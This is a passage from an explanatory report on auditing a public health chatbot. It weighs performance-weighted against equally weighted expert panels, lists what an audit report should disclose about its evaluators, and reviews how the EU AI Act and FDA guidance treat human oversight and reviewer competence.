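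Many experts on real panels are poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke analysed 33 studies in which 320 established experts answered test questions from their own fields. Only 87 had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, weighting experts by their test performance gave all the weight to two of the nine. The resulting estimates had a statistical accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights. The middle estimates were similar under both methods, and the main practical difference was that equal weighting produced ranges that were on average 34% wider.

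### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same formula that had set the weights. It also used the same test questions, which gave the weighted panel an advantage.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighted judgements did better than unweighted ones in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

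Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question favours experts who answered it badly, because it no longer counts against them. Cooke split the questions in half, set the weights on one half and tested them on the other. Weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that it did better in 42 of 49 studies.

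The weighted panels won these comparisons because their ranges were narrower. On new questions, their statistical accuracy was slightly lower than that of the equally weighted panels (0.43, compared with 0.54). A perfect judge of uncertainty would average 0.5. Whether weighting is better therefore depends partly on how much an auditor values precision. The inventor of the weighting method also co-wrote most of the favourable studies, although the data are public.

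The 2020 study also compares how close each panel's middle estimate was to the truth, a test that doesn't rely on the model's own scores. A simple average of the experts' middle estimates had errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted panel's. (Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 corresponds to a reduction of 39%.) The simple average's errors were also 1.46 times as large as those of a panel that combined the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Dividing the two ratios suggests that the equally weighted panel's errors were only about 13% larger than the weighted panel's, and so that most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly.

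In one example from the study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up. Combining their full probability distributions gave a median close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

Critics also doubt that a few test questions can identify the best experts. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, whereas most studies use about ten questions. Cooke and colleagues reply that if differences between experts were just luck, randomly swapping answers among panel members would leave the spread of their scores about the same.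 They found that scores varied far more within the real panels than within the shuffled ones. Both sides can be right, because experts may differ in skill even if ten questions measure the difference poorly.

Calleo also warns that test questions are often related. If all ten questions concern the same helpline in different months, one unusual feature of that helpline could put every true value on the same side of an expert's estimates. In Calleo's simulations, the usual calculation rejected up to 68% of experts whose judgement of uncertainty was perfect, when it should have rejected 5%. Adding more related questions helps only up to a point. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

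For the chatbot, the best default is to ask for ranges and combine them with equal weights. Performance weights are worth adding if the auditor can find enough varied test questions, and the report should then give both results. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights helped most in panels whose best expert was very accurate, and Hemming and colleagues warn that weighting doesn't guarantee an improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in panels of AI models, where simple averaging is competitive when all the models are strong but becomes fragile when unreliable ones join.

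The classical model is less suitable for deciding which individual replies are dangerous. Cooke's own example compares two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is well calibrated at every level, so it rains on 35% of the days given a 35% chance. With the second, it always rains when the forecast is 50% or higher and never rains when it is lower. The second forecaster has very poor statistical accuracy but perfectly separates rainy days from dry ones. An auditor looking for dangerous replies should prefer that kind of evaluator, and can identify one from hits and false alarms on known cases.

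### What the report must disclose

Outsiders can judge the ratings only if the auditor publishes enough detail to check them. For the chatbot, the report should include:

- the exact claim and pass marks, when the auditor fixed them and any later changes
- the chatbot's version, the dates of testing and how the auditor chose the cases
- who selected and paid the evaluators, how much they earned and any ties to the developer or the health service
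- the training materials, the full wording of the form and the direction of every scale
- how many people took the qualification test, how many failed and what happened to them
- the number and types of planted errors, with the evaluators' hit and false-alarm rates
- how much time evaluators spent per case, and whether they saw an answer key, an AI's verdict or each other's ratings
- agreement for each verdict separately, before and after discussion
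- how the auditor combined ratings, and which disagreements remained
- which situations, languages and groups of patients the audit did not cover.

The auditor should also publish the individual ratings, with the evaluators' names removed. Jafari and colleagues published their rubric and their psychiatrists' ratings. The rubric shows that the researchers read the harm scale backwards, and the ratings let anyone redo the analysis. A report with only averages and the claim that "experts reviewed the system" would have hidden the error.

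### What the rules require

The main rules that apply to systems like this chatbot do not require proof that a human evaluator is accurate. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is related, but it covers people who oversee a high-risk system in use, not those who audit it. According to the European Commission's current text, providers must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since people can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often overseers notice errors.

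Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but its wording on overseers doesn't say how to establish competence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also softened the duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Act is stricter about the systems themselves, since Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

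The requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14, 15 and 26, do not apply yet. They start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A public health service that launched its chatbot now could therefore wait more than three years to comply.

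The rules for medical devices may change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical-device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The July amendment moved machinery to a section of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If lawmakers moved medical devices there too, Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

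In the United States, the FDA has guidance on reader studies, which compare clinicians' answers with confirmed diagnoses to find out whether a device helps the clinicians, who stand in for its future users. When a panel of experts decides which patients have the disease, the guidance recommends describing the experts and their method but does not set an accuracy test for them.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make the most direct proposal. They criticise "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, evidence or authority to make an independent judgement. They want organisations to test reviewers' actual power by measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect, how long they spend on each case and how often they override the system or escalate a case. Approving nearly everything could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is checking, and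 planted errors can help tell these apart. The proposal is not law, and Kasneci and Kasneci neither test it nor suggest what share of planted errors a reviewer should have to catch.
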